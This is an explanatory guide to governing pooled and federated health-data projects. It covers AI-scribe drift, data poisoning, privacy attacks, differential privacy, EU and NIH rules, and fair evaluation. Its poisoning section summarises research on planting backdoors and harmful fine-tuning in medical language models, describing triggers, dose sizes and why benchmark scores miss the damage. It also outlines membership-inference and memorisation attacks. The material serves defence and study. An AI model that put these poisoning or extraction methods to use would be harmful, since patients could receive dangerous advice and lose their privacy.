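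Most importantly, no doctor corrected the text between generations. Doctors in hospitals do correct AI drafts, but often lightly. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 volunteer physicians in California who produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in 2024. In the 960 notes with editing data, the physicians typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 15% of the notes untouched. The physicians also reviewed 356 drafts for errors and found that 18% omitted something they would have included, and 5% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

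Omissions are the errors most like the loss of rare findings. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and medicine, notes that they can be the hardest errors to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. Some doctors do notice omissions. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 doctors added 18,140 words to 44,589 AI-written ones and deleted only 2,274.

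A smaller effect may already occur without any retraining. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, put AI-written summaries into 300 real hospital records from before AI scribes, and had other models summarise each stay. When AI text made up half of a record, the summaries' accuracy rating was about 0.5 points lower, on a five-point scale, than when copied human text took up the same space. They also inserted a possible diagnosis that the record didn't support. Their main model repeated it in its summary in 16% to 25% of cases, and the usual quality scores did not change. If a doctor signs such a summary, the false suspicion becomes part of the record that is later pooled for training.

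The experiment by He and colleagues is therefore good evidence of what happens if nobody intervenes, but it isn't a reliable basis for estimating how quickly hospital records will deteriorate. No study has yet followed a real data pool through several rounds of retraining on notes that doctors edited.

### Three controls

The first control is to mark AI-written text when it enters the record, because the origin of a sentence is hard to recover later. At Stanford, each note written with the AI scribe included a section recording that the doctor had reviewed it, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. A pool also needs a record of which passages the software drafted, which version drafted them, and how much the doctor changed. A single label for the whole note would treat an untouched draft like one that a doctor had mostly rewritten. Holders should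 require these details in their contracts with suppliers. In the California pilot, the editing figures came from the supplier and, because of technical problems, covered only 13% of the notes.

Stewards also need a reserve of verified human records. The easiest source is records written before a hospital introduced its AI scribe. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that its hospitals gave the tool to more than 2,400 clinicians, all on 15 January 2025, so anyone using their records has a clear cut-off date. But old records go out of date as treatments change, so the steward should also pay some doctors to write a sample of new notes without AI. A specialist should check each record before it counts as verified, since people make mistakes too.

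The test data should come from this reserve. Otherwise the reference answers will repeat a scribe's omissions, and a model that misses the same findings will be marked correct. The rest of the reserve can be used for training. Results from He and colleagues suggest that training data helps a great deal even when only a quarter of it is real, but they don't establish a safe minimum for other models.

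Finally, the steward should track how often rare findings appear in the notes. Suppose a pool receives 4,000 X-ray reports a month and 0.5% of them, about 20, mention a collapsed lung. A drop to 12 in one month could easily be chance, but a drop from 60 to 36 over a quarter very probably isn't, so the steward should count rare findings over longer periods. The steward should count AI-drafted and human-written reports separately, and compare both with something the AI scribe doesn't write, such as the number of chest drains the hospitals inserted. If mentions of collapsed lungs fall while the number of drains stays level, the notes are missing cases that the hospitals are still treating.

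## Defending the pool against deliberate poisoning

Duplicates and AI-written notes usually get into a pool by accident, but in *data poisoning* someone deliberately adds or alters training records so that the model misbehaves. In a federated pool, a participant can also tamper with the model update it sends back without changing its records, which researchers call *model poisoning*. The hardest attacks to catch leave the model working normally for almost everyone.

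### Who could do it

The most plausible attacker is an employee of a contributing organization, according to *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of 41 security studies. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators all add or edit records as part of their jobs, so they could poison the data without access to the computers that train the model. Someone might do it out of a grudge against their employer, or for a company that wants the model to recommend its drug.

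An intruder could also take over a whole site. Whoever controls a hospital's federated-training computer controls the updates it sends.

An outside supplier can poison a pool without any member knowing. Hospitals may buy labelled data, collect text from the public or start from a model a company has already trained. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation for language models, using experiments in which every member is honest but some of the data the members collected came from an attacker.

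### What poisoning does, and why accuracy tests miss it

Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, so an ordinary test will show it. A *backdoor* is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker chose, and then gives the answer the attacker wanted. A poisoned sepsis model might rate patients whose notes contain a particular phrase as low risk, however ill they are, and score all other patients sensibly.

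An accuracy test misses a backdoor because the test cases don't contain the trigger. Even an attack that affects a whole group of patients may barely change the average. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right, including 9 of the 10 from one group. If an attack makes it fail on every patient in that group, its score falls from 90% to 89.1%, which most stewards would put down to chance.

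In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the harm from poisoned training data with test scores. They fine-tuned several language models, meaning they continued training the finished models on a smaller set of examples, some of which had harmful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 99.5% of a set of real patient notes after fine-tuning on clean examples, but for only 20.4% after fine-tuning on poisoned ones. The share of its answers with dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%.

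Poisoning hardly changed the models' scores on medical exam questions. On one standard set, the model trained to discourage vaccination scored 78.9%, against 81.9% for the clean version. The model trained to suggest dangerous drug combinations scored 80.2%, against 80.8%. A steward who relied on exam questions would have had little reason to hold back either model.

Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues found the same problem in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, which AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website, summarises in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They replaced a little of the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, with false medical articles written by another AI model. The technology news site TechSpot reports that when the false material made up 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of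 the model's answers contained incorrect information. Clean models also make mistakes, so the poisoning did not cause all of these errors. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks.

### Does the number of planted samples matter more than their share?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether a big pool dilutes a small attack. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Training text increased in proportion to model size, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

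The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size and failed with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If success had depended on that share, the largest model would have taken many more documents to poison.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the team taught a model with 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

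The result may not extend to more complicated behaviour, which may take more samples to teach than gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives the safety training that normally follows. In a smaller experiment, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. The largest model in the study is also small compared with those that hospitals increasingly use, which can have more than 100 billion parameters.

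In medical fine-tuning experiments, Yang and colleagues found that harm grew as the poisoned share of the examples rose. For some behaviours it levelled off only when about three-quarters of the examples were poisoned. This seems to contradict the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share. The results probably differ because a hidden trigger almost never occurs in clean data, so no clean example contradicts what the attacker teaches. Yang and colleagues were changing how the model answered ordinary patient notes, and every clean example taught it the opposite. If this explanation is right, a steward should consider the number of poisoned examples when guarding against hidden triggers, and their share when guarding against drift in a model's general advice.

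The *Nature Medicine* study can't settle whether poisoning takes a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of false articles, because it measured the dose only as a share. Its best-known figure, that poisoning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model would take 40,000 false articles, is a calculation. It assumes that the share has to stay at 0.001% however large the training set is, and nobody trained that model on poisoned data to check.

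### What 250 in a million means for a pool

Abtahi and colleagues apply these numbers to health care. In one of their scenarios, an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a pool of a million (0.025%), and the model begins to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients.

The scenario is hypothetical, like the paper's eight others. The detection delays, commonly 6 to 12 months and sometimes years, are expert estimates rather than measurements. The paper concludes that 100 to 500 samples are enough to compromise a medical model, but the experiments behind this figure were done in laboratories, many on general-purpose image and text collections, and in the largest of them 100 documents were too few. The paper also describes the European Health Data Space as a federated-learning system, although the Space relies mainly on secure environments. The paper is useful for identifying where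 a pool is exposed, but it is weak evidence of how often attacks happen or how long they last.

Random checks would probably not find 250 bad records in a million. A steward would have to sample about 12,000 records to have a 95% chance of drawing even one, and a reviewer would then have to recognise it as false.

Checking each contributor separately takes as much work as sampling the whole pool, but the contributors can divide the work, and a bad record can be traced to its source. Suppose the pool has 50 hospitals with 20,000 records each, and one hospital supplied all 250 bad records. They make up 1.25% of that hospital's records, so a sample of about 240 would probably include at least one. If the steward doesn't know which hospital to suspect, it has to sample 240 records at each, or 12,000 in total. If it already suspects one hospital, 240 records are enough.

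### Checking who submitted what, and screening for outliers

Because reviewers will miss many planted records, the steward should limit how many one person can add or change without anyone noticing. Each record should name the holder, the account that entered it, and the date and author of every later change. A signed log makes those details harder to falsify. The steward can then look for patterns, such as one account that keeps editing old diagnoses.

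Suppose a hospital reviews any account that changes more than 50 labels in a month. Someone who wanted to alter 250 would have to spread the work over five months or face a review. The rule wouldn't stop a technician from mislabeling new scans, so the hospital also needs a second person to confirm a sample of new labels. It should apply the same checks to data it buys, treating the supplier as another contributor.

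Privacy law complicates this kind of monitoring. Abtahi and colleagues argue that many hospitals avoid searching for patterns across identifiable patients because they fear breaking it. They accept that American and European law both allow such analysis for security under certain conditions, so the obstacles are more practical than legal. A steward can remove most of them by writing security monitoring into the members' agreement at the start.

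*Outlier screening* flags records or model updates that differ sharply from the rest. Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026), in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, screened each participant's update before averaging and used an averaging method that limits the effect of any malicious updates that got through. This greatly reduced the damage from simulated attacks on breast-cancer datasets. They acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that hospitals' data differ for honest reasons and those differences help hide malicious updates.

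Screening individual examples can be more precise. In Zhao and colleagues' method, each member calculates how each of its examples would change the model and groups those with similar effects. The member sends the steward only the average effect of its largest group. The steward combines these averages into a common reference, and each member discards the examples whose effects don't group with that reference.

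The method found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples and cut the attacks' success almost to zero. The shared reference seems to matter, because when ten members each ran an existing detection method on their own data, they missed between 21% and 53% of the poisoned examples. But in the main tests, one example in ten was poisoned. Grouping is much harder when only 250 in a million are poisoned, or one in 4,000, so the method may do far worse against a small attack.

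### Robust averaging

In a federated pool, one extreme update can distort the whole model. If five hospitals of equal size return 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 9.0 for one parameter, the mean is 2.6, more than twice the value from any of the first four.

*Robust averaging* replaces the mean with a calculation that extreme values can't move far. The simplest version takes the median, or middle value. The median of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0 is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the hospital that sent 9.0 had sent 900. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the others, which gives about 1.03. Krum compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours.

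The trouble is that an honest hospital can be extreme too. Suppose that the fifth hospital is the specialist liver centre, where many patients have raised lactate without an infection, and it correctly returns 0.1:

| Fifth hospital | Value it returns | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hospital | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Attacker | 9.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Liver centre | 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.0 |

The median is the same in all three cases, so it removes the liver centre's influence as completely as the attacker's. The shared model then reacts to lactate ten times as strongly as it should for the centre's patients. If the steward applies the median in every round, the centre can train for months without changing that parameter.

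Using the median to flag unusual updates for review is often better than using it to remove them automatically. When a hospital's update lies far from the median, the steward can leave it out of that round and ask someone at the hospital to check the records. The cause may be an attack, but it could also be a wrong unit or a group of patients whose data the model badly needs. Review takes longer than automatic removal, so it suits a pool of ten hospitals better than one of ten thousand phones.

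Permanently excluding a hospital removes good records from the pool even when the hospital does hold poisoned data. If 250 of its 20,000 records are bad, the pool also loses the 19,750 good ones.

Robust averaging also wastes a lot of information in a small pool. The three sepsis hospitals returned 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the median uses only the middle value. The method assumes that most members send sound updates. If a supplier has poisoned everybody's data, all the updates shift in the same direction and none stands out. Zhao and colleagues ran 16 tests of this kind. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in 13 of them with ordinary averaging and in 12 with the median.

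The steward also has to see each hospital's update to calculate a median. Encryption that reveals only the total protects the hospitals' privacy but usually rules this out.

### Reference tests and independent models

A *reference test* checks each site's model on trusted cases before the steward adds it to the average. The cases should come from the reserve of verified human records, and the steward should report the results by type of patient. For example, a separate set of verified cases from liver patients would keep the liver centre's model from getting an unfairly low score.

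Testing against reference cases catches broad damage and mislabelled diseases, but it misses a backdoor unless the cases happen to contain the trigger. The steward should hold the cases and run the test itself where it can, because a compromised site could report a false score.

Comparing independently trained models may catch attacks that a fixed test cannot, since the comparison runs on real patients as they arrive. Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models side by side and sending a case to a clinician when the models disagree. Models trained on different data are unlikely to share a backdoor, but models of different designs trained on the same poisoned pool may all learn the same trigger. A steward with enough records could train one model on data from half of the hospitals and a second on data from the other half, so that an attack through one hospital reaches only one model.

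Models also disagree for ordinary reasons, as doctors do. The same paper puts disagreement among expert radiologists at about 3% to 5% of cases. If two models differ on 4% of 10,000 patients, an attack that added 20 cases to those 400 would be easy to miss. The steward should therefore watch for disagreement concentrated in one hospital or one group of patients. No one has yet tested in a clinic whether this approach detects poisoning, and two of its four proponents helped develop the framework it uses.

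Software can also check a language model's answers against a database of established medical facts. A checker built for the *Nature Medicine* study caught 91.9% of the harmful content from the study's poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution. It missed about one harmful answer in twelve. The method works only for statements that a database can contradict, so it would not help with a risk score or a tumour outline.

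### Do laboratory attacks work in real federated systems?

Many experiments on federated poisoning give the attacker unrealistic advantages. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object that researchers often assume that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of participants and takes part in every round, and that participants hold similar data. They repeated six backdoor attacks under stricter conditions, simulating 100 participants with uneven data and unreliable connections. The attacker controlled 1% to 10% of them, and the server picked ten participants at random for each round.

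Several attacks that had looked almost unbeatable became unreliable. On one dataset, one attack stayed effective while three others mostly failed. Another attack succeeded at one setting but also wrecked the model's ordinary accuracy, so an operator would have noticed. On image and text data, however, several attacks still worked well, and the simulation used no defences. Chen and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but overstated in the literature.

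Chen and colleagues' conditions fit phones much better than hospitals. If each round randomly selects 10% of phones, the chance that a particular phone takes part in five rounds running is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. In a hospital consortium, every member usually takes part in every round. If one hospital in ten is compromised, the attacker controls 10% of the participants in every round, which is close to the assumption that Chen and colleagues criticise. The reassuring part of their result therefore applies poorly to pools where an error can injure someone.

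Other features of a consortium make an attack less likely. Members are known organisations that have signed contracts with penalties, whereas the owner of a phone can be anonymous. An attacker would have to get inside a hospital or already work there. Nobody has measured how far this offsets members' constant access, so a steward can't estimate its own risk from published success rates.

Chen and colleagues list 14 federated platforms and simulators, of which only three (IBM's, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower) come with a robust averaging rule. A steward who wants such a rule should check that a platform includes it before choosing that platform.

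It is unclear whether anyone has deliberately poisoned a working health or industry pool. Abtahi and colleagues describe no confirmed case and state that their scenarios are not documented incidents. The closest real event they cite is the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a company's software before it went out to thousands of organisations. The attack shows that attackers will use a trusted supplier to reach many victims, but it did not involve training data. The lack of reported cases is only mildly reassuring, because the effects of a successful backdoor would look like ordinary model errors, which few hospitals would investigate as sabotage.

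Honest mistakes are certain to occur, as they did in Site 48's outlines for the glioblastoma project. A steward with a limited budget should therefore pay first for the defences that catch both mistakes and poisoning: named contributors, samples from every hospital and separate reference tests for each site. Robust averaging and parallel models can be added when the pool is large enough to tolerate the loss of data.

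## Limiting what trained models reveal about the data

A steward who inspects each hospital's model update has a better chance of catching a bad one, but both the update and the finished model can reveal something about that hospital's patients. *Disclosure* is the release of information about people or trade secrets through a model or its updates, and it can happen even when no record leaves the hospital.

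### How information escapes

*Reconstruction* means working backwards from an update to the records behind it. Suppose a hospital trains the sepsis model on a single patient with a lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 120. In a simple model that multiplies each measurement by a parameter and then adds a constant, one training step changes each parameter in proportion to the patient's measurement. If the constant falls by 0.005, the lactate parameter falls by 0.005 × 4 = 0.02 and the heart-rate parameter by 0.005 × 120 = 0.6. Anyone who sees the update can divide these changes by 0.005 to recover the patient's exact measurements.

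An update computed from 1,000 patients blends their values, which makes any one patient's data much harder to recover. But an observer sees a new update in every round, and Scheibner and colleagues point out that watching a model change gives an attacker more information than a single set of statistics.

In *membership inference*, an attacker who already has a person's record tests whether it was in the training data. The attacker runs the record through the model and looks at how confident the answer is, because models tend to be more confident about cases they trained on. Proof that someone took part in a study can reveal sensitive information, such as an HIV diagnosis if everyone in the study has HIV.

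A model can also *memorise* records, so that someone who enters part of a patient's history gets the rest of it back. Models that write text or predict a patient's next medical event, as Foresight does, are the most exposed because they work by continuing a history. A correct continuation doesn't prove memorisation, though. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, give the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom a good model should suggest tuberculosis. If the model suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain, because the training data included that patient's diagnosis, it is disclosing a record.

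### Tests on health models

Ubaida and colleagues, the autism researchers who closed the leaks in a brain-scan system, also attacked a model of their own. They trained a network on half of their 871 participants, then tried to tell that half from the other. Their attacks scored 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. The network scored 0.61 at recognising autism in people it hadn't trained on, so the attacks identified its training participants better than it identified autism. A steward could have suspected that such attacks would work without running one, because the network was 30.5 percentage points more accurate on the people it had trained on than on the others.

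Health-record models have done better. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested one trained on MIMIC-IV, a large research database of American hospital records, and looked for diagnoses that appeared in more than 30% of its predicted futures for a patient. Given only age and sex, the model never predicted a sensitive diagnosis that often. Given the first 50 codes of a record, excluding any that directly revealed the condition, it predicted a mental-health diagnosis for 202 patients, and about 72% of those predictions were right.

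Some of the correct predictions followed from general medical knowledge. One patient's blood test showed a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV. The team was more worried about a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the futures it generated for this patient. But heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, so even this prediction might come from a general pattern.

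Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a model on 228,508 patients from the same database, adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's history. Nothing in the history can predict the label, so the model can do better than chance only by memorising. Its score for recovering the label rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 for patients in the training data, but stayed at about 0.5 for other patients.

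To check that the test could detect strong memorisation, they overtrained a model on just 1,000 patients. It recovered the labels almost perfectly.

Researchers also tested whether the model leaked diagnoses. For each of 300 training patients with depression, they gave the model the shortest opening of the patient's history that was unique in the training data, and had it continue the history 20 times. Depression appeared in 16.4% of these continuations, compared with 16.8% for similar patients the model had never seen and 11.0% for training patients without depression. The model had therefore learned something about who becomes depressed, but it showed no sign of remembering individuals.

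These results are encouraging for large pools, but they are averages and could obscure a few badly exposed patients. The prompts were also deliberately short, and a diagnosis late in a long history could fall outside the part the model generated. The random labels are better evidence of memorisation, but they show only that the model can retain one arbitrary fact per patient.

The 1,000-patient model matters most for small contributors, such as the smallest sepsis hospital, which also has 1,000 records. A few passes over those records in each round are much less training than the 10,000 steps that produced near-perfect recall, but a personalised version that the hospital keeps training on its own patients gets closer to that amount. The hospital should test that version separately before sharing it.

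### Secure aggregation

*Secure aggregation* lets a steward calculate the total of the members' updates without seeing any single one. Suppose hospital A's update for one parameter is 5 and hospital B's is 3. The two hospitals privately agree on a random number, 7.

1. A adds 7 to its update and sends 12.
2. B subtracts 7 from its update and sends −4.
3. The steward adds 12 and −4 and gets 8, the correct total. The average is 4.

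The masks, +7 and −7, cancel in the sum. With more hospitals, each pair agrees on its own mask, which one partner adds and the other subtracts. Real systems pick masks from a very large range, so that a masked value like 12 reveals nothing about the original 5. They also use new masks for every parameter in every round.

If B's connection fails after A has sent its value, the steward has 12 and cannot remove the mask, so the software needs a recovery procedure. With only two members, the method protects them from the steward but not from each other. Once A learns that the total is 8, it can subtract its own update of 5 to find that B's was 3. In a pool of ten, nine members would have to combine their updates to work out the tenth member's.

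Scheibner and colleagues describe a more elaborate alternative that calculates on encrypted numbers. Each site holds a fragment of the key, so nobody can decrypt anything unless all the sites agree, and the sites decrypt only the final result.

Neither method changes what the final result reveals. If the shared model has memorised a patient's history, anyone who can use the model may be able to get it out.

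### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* addresses the finished model. The software adds random noise during training, so that the result would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data was included. Formally, a training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set S of possible results:

probability that M(D) is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that M(D′) is in S

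ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*, and smaller values mean stronger protection. Many systems also allow a tiny probability, δ, that the guarantee fails.

The definition limits how well any membership attack can do. Let p be the chance that the attacker says "she was in the data" when she was, and q the chance of saying so when she wasn't. The definition requires p ≤ e^ε × q. For the opposite answer, it requires 1 − q ≤ e^ε × (1 − p). The largest gap between p and q that satisfies both is:

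p − q = (e^ε − 1) ÷ (e^ε + 1)

This gap is the attacker's *advantage*, which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

| ε | Largest possible advantage | Most the attacker can be right, if half the candidates were in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73% |
| 8 | Almost 1 | 99.97% |

A real attacker may be far less successful than the limit allows. At ε = 8, the noise may still defeat every known attack, but the limit is no longer strict enough to guarantee this.

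The guarantee also depends on what counts as "one person". If the guarantee covers a single record and a patient has ten, her ε is ten times larger. A project that reports ε = 0.1 per record therefore gives her ε = 1, and the limit on the attacker's advantage rises from 0.05 to 0.46. Protecting the whole patient means limiting the combined effect of all her records, which is difficult if she was treated at two hospitals that use different patient numbers.

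Protection can also cover a whole site, so that nobody can tell whether a particular hospital or drug company took part. This suits competing companies, but it needs the most noise because one site out of 17 affects the model much more than one patient out of 871 and is therefore much harder to hide.

### What a stated noise level means

Ubaida and colleagues tried noise in a federated version of their autism project, with 17 sites and 30 rounds. Each site scaled its update down to a maximum size and then added noise of 0.8 times that maximum. When the steward averages 17 updates, the random errors partly cancel:

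0.8 ÷ √17 ≈ 0.2

The project's documents gave the noise level as 0.8, but the averaged noise in the shared model was only 0.2, so a reader would overestimate it about fourfold. The privacy software returned a budget of ε ≈ 58, which guarantees almost no privacy, and Ubaida and colleagues consider even that figure optimistic because the averaged noise was so low.

That last step is debatable, because averaging shrinks each site's contribution as well as the noise. If all the sites count equally, one site can move the average by at most 1/17 of the maximum, or about 0.06, which is less than a third of the 0.2 noise. A site's contribution is therefore harder to detect from the average alone than from a single update, where the noise is 0.8 and the contribution can be 1. If the average weights sites by size, the noise hides the largest site, with 172 of the 871 participants, much less well.

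A steward should ask for numbers showing how much noise there is in whatever an attacker could see, and the most that one patient's or one site's data could change what the attacker sees.

The noise provided no meaningful privacy guarantee, and it also lowered the model's score from 0.630 to 0.500, which is chance. The maximum size applies to the update as a whole, but the noise is added to every parameter, so in a network with many parameters the total noise can be much larger than the update.

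In another experiment, each site sent a probability for each participant, and a small program combined these using a few weights. The team added noise to two of those weights but not to the probabilities the sites sent. The score stayed at 0.703 with a reported ε of about 6.4, but that ε didn't cover the probabilities. When the team added noise to them as well, the score fell from 0.690 to 0.519.

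These results come from a small dataset with a weak signal, and they overstate how much damage the noise does in larger pools. The noise needed to hide one patient stays about the same as a pool grows, so it distorts an average over 100,000 patients less than one over 871. Scheibner and colleagues also suggest keeping the updates encrypted throughout training and adding noise only once, to the final result, which does less damage than adding it to every update in every round.

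### Hidden updates and bad updates

Secure aggregation also hides faulty updates. If a labelling error makes hospital B's update 300 instead of 3, B sends 293 and the steward gets a total of 305. The steward can see that something is wrong but not which hospital caused it. *Data Access and Governance* (2026), a guide for American academic hospitals, recommends that federated consortia inspect members' updates for tampering, but they can't do that if nobody can see them.

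Several compromises are possible:

- **Mask within groups.** Twelve hospitals can form four groups of three, so that the steward sees four totals, and an odd one narrows the search to three hospitals. Changing the groups each round would help to identify the culprit, but it would also help a curious steward to isolate an honest hospital's update.
- **Check before masking.** Each hospital's software can refuse to send an update above an agreed size, and cryptographic proofs can confirm this without revealing the update. This stops the 300 but not a backdoor of normal size.
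- **Keep sealed copies.** The members can store every update in encrypted form and split the key between them. If the shared model fails a reference test, they open the updates from that round. A member with something to hide could withhold its part of the key, so the agreement should make refusal a reason for suspension.
- **Inspect inside protected hardware.** Software in a sealed part of a computer can test each update and report only whether it passed. Scheibner and colleagues caution that this means trusting the hardware's maker, and that people keep discovering new weaknesses in such systems.

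Whether a pool should mask its members' model updates depends on whom the members distrust. A new hospital pool is probably at more risk from mislabelled records than from its own steward. It could reasonably let two or three named people see individual updates, with every access logged, until the labels have proved reliable. Competing drug companies have more reason to mask their updates from the start and accept that faults will take longer to find.

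### When model weights are personal data

If a model's parameters count as personal data, European privacy law covers storing, copying and selling the model, much as it covers the records used to train it. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board decided that regulators must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it, or extract their personal data by querying it.

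The opinion adds that unlawful training can make it unlawful to use the model, unless the developer has properly anonymised the model. This matters in disputes like the one over Foresight, where the legal basis for training is in doubt. But the opinion is an incomplete guide for hospitals because, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, it leaves out "special categories" of data, which include health data.

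In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on a related case, EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had sent coded comments from a bank's shareholders to the accounting firm Deloitte without mentioning this in its privacy notice. Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026) explain in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* that the ruling is the background to the EDPB's position that anonymity depends on who has the data. But the SRB still had to tell the shareholders who would get their comments, because it could identify the shareholders when it collected the data. A hospital that sends coded scans to a company should therefore expect to tell its patients, even if the company could never identify them.

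The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), still a draft, apply this reasoning to models. If someone can prompt a model with a few details about a patient and learn something new about her, the model may contain her personal data. One way to tell whether the answer came from her record or from general patterns is to compare it with the answer from a model trained without her record. If both models give the same answer, it isn't drawn from her data.

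Differential privacy uses the same comparison, so a small ε for each patient would be strong evidence that a model is anonymous. Stibbe and colleagues' comparison of training patients with unseen ones is a rougher, less demanding version. Either could help the sepsis company convince the staff who check what leaves a secure environment that its model is anonymous.

Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if everyone in it is safe from identification, so a low average risk is not enough. A contract that forbids users to identify patients also doesn't count as a legal prohibition, so a steward can't rely on such a contract to make a model anonymous. The EDPB advises repeating the assessment from time to time, because attacks improve.

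The European Commission has proposed revising the legal definition of personal data to reflect the ruling. The EDPB and the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions objected in February 2026, according to the National Law Review.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds and stores much of the world's genetic research data. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies a generative model trained on genetic data that researchers need permission to use, and the model's parameters, as derivatives of that data. Researchers may share the model only with collaborators who also have NIH approval, and may not keep it when the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project. NIH describes this as an interim position until it issues further guidance.

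The rule avoids arguments about ε, but it treats all models the same, however much they have memorised. It also covers only generative models, so a classifier could expose its participants as readily as the autism network did and still fall outside the notice.

Under the rule, if one site in a federated pool trains a generative model on controlled NIH data, every site that receives the shared model would need NIH approval. Before the first training round, the members should find out whether anyone plans to use such data.

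NIH has since tightened the terms for people who build software with its controlled data. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) forbids them to pass on or sell derivatives, requires them to destroy every copy when they finish, and gives them 24 hours to report a breach. In a separate draft policy, NIH (2025) proposed requiring permission for more kinds of data, including personal health data, individual results from clinical trials and images of the head. According to Harvard Medical School's list of policy changes, *Immediate*, NIH was still considering the draft in November 2026. If NIH adopts it, brain scans like those in the autism project would need the same kind of protection as genetic data, and NIH would have to decide whether its rule on models should cover them too.

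## Measuring what pooling adds to model performance

Members spend money and months of legal work on pooling, and the noise added to protect patients can make the shared model worse. They therefore need to know whether the shared model beats the model each could have had alone. Published results often show only whether it beats the model that training started from, which is an easier test.

### What a fair test compares

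A fair test scores up to four models on the same cases:

- each member's own model, trained only on its own data;
- the best public model that members could have downloaded;
- the federated model;
- a model trained on a central copy of everyone's data, if the law and the members allow one.

Comparing the pooled model with each member's own model shows whether joining was worthwhile. Comparing it with a model trained only on public data shows whether using private data was worthwhile, and comparing it with a centrally trained model shows how much performance the pool lost by leaving records where they were. Competing drug companies usually can't make a central copy of their records, but they can first try the comparison on data they are free to copy. Apheris, which supplies federated software to drug companies, ran tests in the cloud on two protein models and reports that federated training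 can match central training with the right setup.

The steward should make these comparisons site by site. Suppose the three sepsis hospitals get the ranking scores below, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A fourth hospital contributed no data.

| | Largest hospital | Middle hospital | Liver centre | Weighted average | Fourth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own model | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.778 | – |
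| Best public model | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.728 | 0.73 |
| Federated model | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.796 | 0.78 |
| Central-copy model | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.812 | 0.79 |

The average, which weights each hospital by its number of records, rises from 0.778 to 0.796, so the steward could truthfully announce that the shared model beat the members' own. But at the liver centre the score falls from 0.70 to 0.64, so its doctors should keep their existing model. The central-copy model does better there, perhaps because an analyst who compared the records noticed the liver patients and added liver disease as an input.

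Testing at the fourth hospital is *external validation*. The usual alternative is cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) explains that cross-validation estimates performance only within similar data, and that external validation on independently collected data is stronger evidence that a model will work elsewhere. If no hospital outside the pool is available for testing, the pool can train the model several times, leaving out a different member each time. With three hospitals this triples the computing, but the model is tested at every hospital without having trained on that hospital's data.

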